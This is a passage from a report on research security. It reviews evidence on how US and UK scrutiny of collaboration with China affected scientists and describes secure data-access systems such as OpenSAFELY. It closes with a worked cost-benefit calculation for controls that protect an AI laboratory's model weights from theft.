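One study compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. The two groups followed similar trends before 2018. Afterwards, relative to the comparison group, the scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1 percent fewer biomedical papers and their papers received 10.1 percent fewer citations.

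By July 2021, disclosed investigations had involved 214 scientists. Even if all of them were in the group with Chinese partners, they would be only 0.6 percent of it, too few to explain the fall. Most of the effect must therefore have been on scientists who had not been investigated. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists. Several had become less willing to start projects with colleagues in China and had changed topics instead.

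The pandemic overlaps with most of the period, and China's long closure could have hurt scientists with Chinese partners more than others. But the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was wider in fields that relied more on NIH money and on work with China. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Chinese colleagues may have cited these scientists less because they no longer worked together, even if the papers were just as good.

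*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers more fields, including computing. It matches 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with scientists from other countries. From 2019, the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than the second. Their funding from all sources fell by 10.8 percent, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

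By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese ties were still publishing, compared with 95 percent of the others. The departures were concentrated in engineering and computing and in mathematics and physical science. Many who stayed changed topics, which protected some of their funding in less sensitive fields but not in the most affected ones, such as digital hardware and nanotechnology.

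Some of these scientists may have received less funding because they stopped applying, rather than because agencies turned them down. Earlier surveys found that senior scientists had become less likely to seek federal grants. The political climate would still have caused harm, but a clearer rule about what is allowed might reduce that harm without any loss of security.

Neither study tests a routine partner review. Investigations can end careers, so a scientist who has watched one may react much more strongly than one who only has to fill in a disclosure form. The 2.1 and 17.5 percent figures therefore indicate the harm that badly handled enforcement can do, more than the effect of a routine review. Bans could have larger effects than reviews because they exclude partners that a review might approve.

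### The British "chilling effect"

British evidence relies more on academics' own accounts. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) covers a University of Manchester report, published in September, which found that academics were critical of tighter security measures. The researchers analysed publications to find academics with foreign partners, and also conducted a large survey and in-depth interviews, according to the University of Manchester's *Building resilience in international research collaboration*. The national funding agency paid for the project, and Universities UK International supported it.

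On its own, a survey like this can show whether academics feel discouraged and what they say they have changed, but not how many partnerships the rules prevented or whether those partnerships would have been safe. Academics who have had trouble with a review may also be more likely to answer.

Confusing rules also seem to discourage academics. Research Professional News' *Call for clearer guidance among signs that growth in UK-China research partnerships* reported that many of the more than 80 British academics in an earlier RAND Europe survey were "confused and frustrated" by the government's ambiguous policy on China. The sample was small, but the complaint suggests that clearer guidance would be an inexpensive improvement. TransforM's *Understanding Academic Responses to Research Security* (2026), a summary of related Manchester research, likewise names raising awareness and involving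 colleagues as the main ways to get academics to adopt security practices.

Britain has a lot at stake. It publishes more papers with China than any country except the United States, according to the Russell Group, which represents large British research universities and has an interest in keeping those links.

### What reviews have caught

The NIH investigations are one of the few examples with public numbers. They involved 214 scientists from at least 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs. Most cases involved failure to disclose foreign support, which can hide a serious conflict of interest but is not theft.

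In the editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the Science journals, argued that the Justice Department's programme had produced very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. This criticism concerns prosecutions rather than security reviews. An absence of prosecutions would not show whether reviews work, since it could mean either that they stopped bad partnerships early or that there were few to stop.

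Theft from research institutions happens. In March 2026 a researcher at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas pleaded guilty to charges that QS Insights, a higher-education magazine, describes as economic espionage. He worked for the centre, so a review limited to foreign partner organisations would not have covered him.

Security officials may know of many more cases than they can publish. WiredGov's *The Government Needs to Send a Wake-Up Call on Research Security* argues that British universities face a serious and sustained threat, but that anonymous case studies in specialist reports do not persuade academics. Publishing more detail would help outsiders judge the benefits, although it could expose sources or embarrass the universities that reported the problem.

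In October 2026 the company Digital Science published an attempt to measure how much research is exposed to risk. It analysed more than 3 million papers from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal funding, and checked the authors' employers against American and allied governments' lists of restricted organisations. It found 14,549 researchers who had been affiliated with both a listed organisation and, for two years or less, an American one. They made up 48.2 percent of all researchers with both kinds of affiliation, which implies a total of about 30,000.

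Security reviews could miss relevant past jobs of scholars on short stays. These visitors usually list the American host as their affiliation on papers, so a check of the current employer may not reveal an earlier post at a listed university. Reviewers can catch many of these cases by asking about past employers, as NIST's procedure does.

The count of 14,549 researchers is based on where people worked and includes no evidence that any of them took anything. An affiliation may have ended before the visit, or before a government listed the organisation. Digital Science also sells research-security data, so it benefits if universities screen more people. Its own figures are fairly reassuring, since the share of federally funded papers with a listed affiliation fell by 30 percent between 2018 and 2025. Xueying Han, who wrote the analysis, recommends basing checks on how sensitive the research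 is rather than limiting collaboration more broadly.

### Sharing that secure systems make possible

Security can also make partnerships possible, because an owner may agree to share something in a protected setting that it would otherwise withhold. Google's pilot with outside evaluators is one example.

In 2021 England's health service intended to collect family doctors' records in a central database for planning and research. More than a million people opted out within weeks, and the government postponed the plan. Ministers then promised not to start collecting records until they had met several conditions, including a secure environment where researchers could analyse the records without taking copies away.

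OpenSAFELY, a system that researchers at Oxford had developed with partners in 2020, already worked in much the same way. Researchers write their code using made-up records. The system then runs the code on the real records where they are stored, and trained staff check the results before releasing them. Anyone can see a log of what has been run. In one early study, the team analysed the records of 17 million adults to find out who was most likely to die of COVID-19. OpenSAFELY had the support of doctors' organisations that had called for the central collection to be delayed.

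The two systems differed in more than their design. OpenSAFELY started during an emergency, when the government had used special powers to make health organisations share data for work on COVID-19, and those powers may have mattered as much as the design. The central database also suffered from poor publicity and a short deadline for opting out. Still, the doctors' support suggests that the way researchers got access made a difference.

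AI partners can learn from this arrangement, but the threats differ. Doctors mostly worried that companies and officials would misuse hospital records, while a foreign intelligence service may try to steal a frontier model's weights. A system that reassures doctors might be far too weak to protect those weights.

### When a control is worth its cost

A security control is worth having when the fall in the chance of theft, multiplied by the loss that a theft would cause, is greater than the control's cost plus the cost of delay:

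(chance without the control − chance with it) × loss > direct cost + cost of delay

Suppose a laboratory wants to add outside audits and stricter access rules to protect the weights of a capable model. It estimates that a theft would cost $50 million and that the measures would cut the yearly chance of one from 3 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is 2 percent of $50 million, or $1 million a year.

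The security reviews and encryption cost $400,000 a year in staff and equipment. They also take 5 percent of the time of 20 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year, which adds another $200,000. The measures are worth the total cost of $600,000 a year.

| Term | Value in the example | Can the laboratory measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft without the control | 3% a year | No; public cases are few, and victims may not notice a theft |
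| Chance of theft with the control | 1% a year | No; a break-in test shows whether one team got in, not how often thieves will try |
| Loss from a theft | $50 million | Partly; it knows what the model cost, but not what a rival would gain or what harm a criminal could do |
| Direct cost | $400,000 a year | Yes, from bills and payroll |
| Cost of delay | $200,000 a year | Partly; it can time the work, but the value of finishing sooner is a guess |

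Whether the security measures are worth their cost depends on the chance of theft without them and how much they reduce it, neither of which anyone can measure. If the chance was only 1 percent and the measures halved it, they would save $250,000 a year but cost more than twice that.

The laboratory can avoid some of the guesswork by calculating how much the measures must reduce the chance of theft to pay for themselves. Dividing their $600,000 cost by the $50 million loss from a theft gives a reduction of at least 1.2 percentage points in the yearly chance. Security staff may find it easier to judge whether that is plausible than to estimate the chance of theft both with and without the measures. For a frontier model whose theft would cost $1 billion, the same measures would need to cut the chance by only 0.06 points. For a paper that the partners are about to publish, preventing theft would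 bring almost no benefit because little would be lost.

The example leaves out partnerships that end or never form. Suppose the stricter rules also create a 10 percent chance each year that a foreign partner will leave, and its work is worth $5 million. That adds $500,000 to the expected cost, bringing it to $1.1 million, so the measures are no longer worth having. A laboratory that counts only its bills and its researchers' time would miss this cost.

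The laboratory might also underestimate the loss by leaving out harm to people outside the partnership, who would bear most of the damage if someone used a stolen model for cyberattacks. If the laboratory included another $50 million of harm to others, the expected saving would double to $2 million, enough to justify the measures even with the risk of losing the partner. A government has a reason to require a control in that situation, because the laboratory would pay for it while others received much of the benefit.
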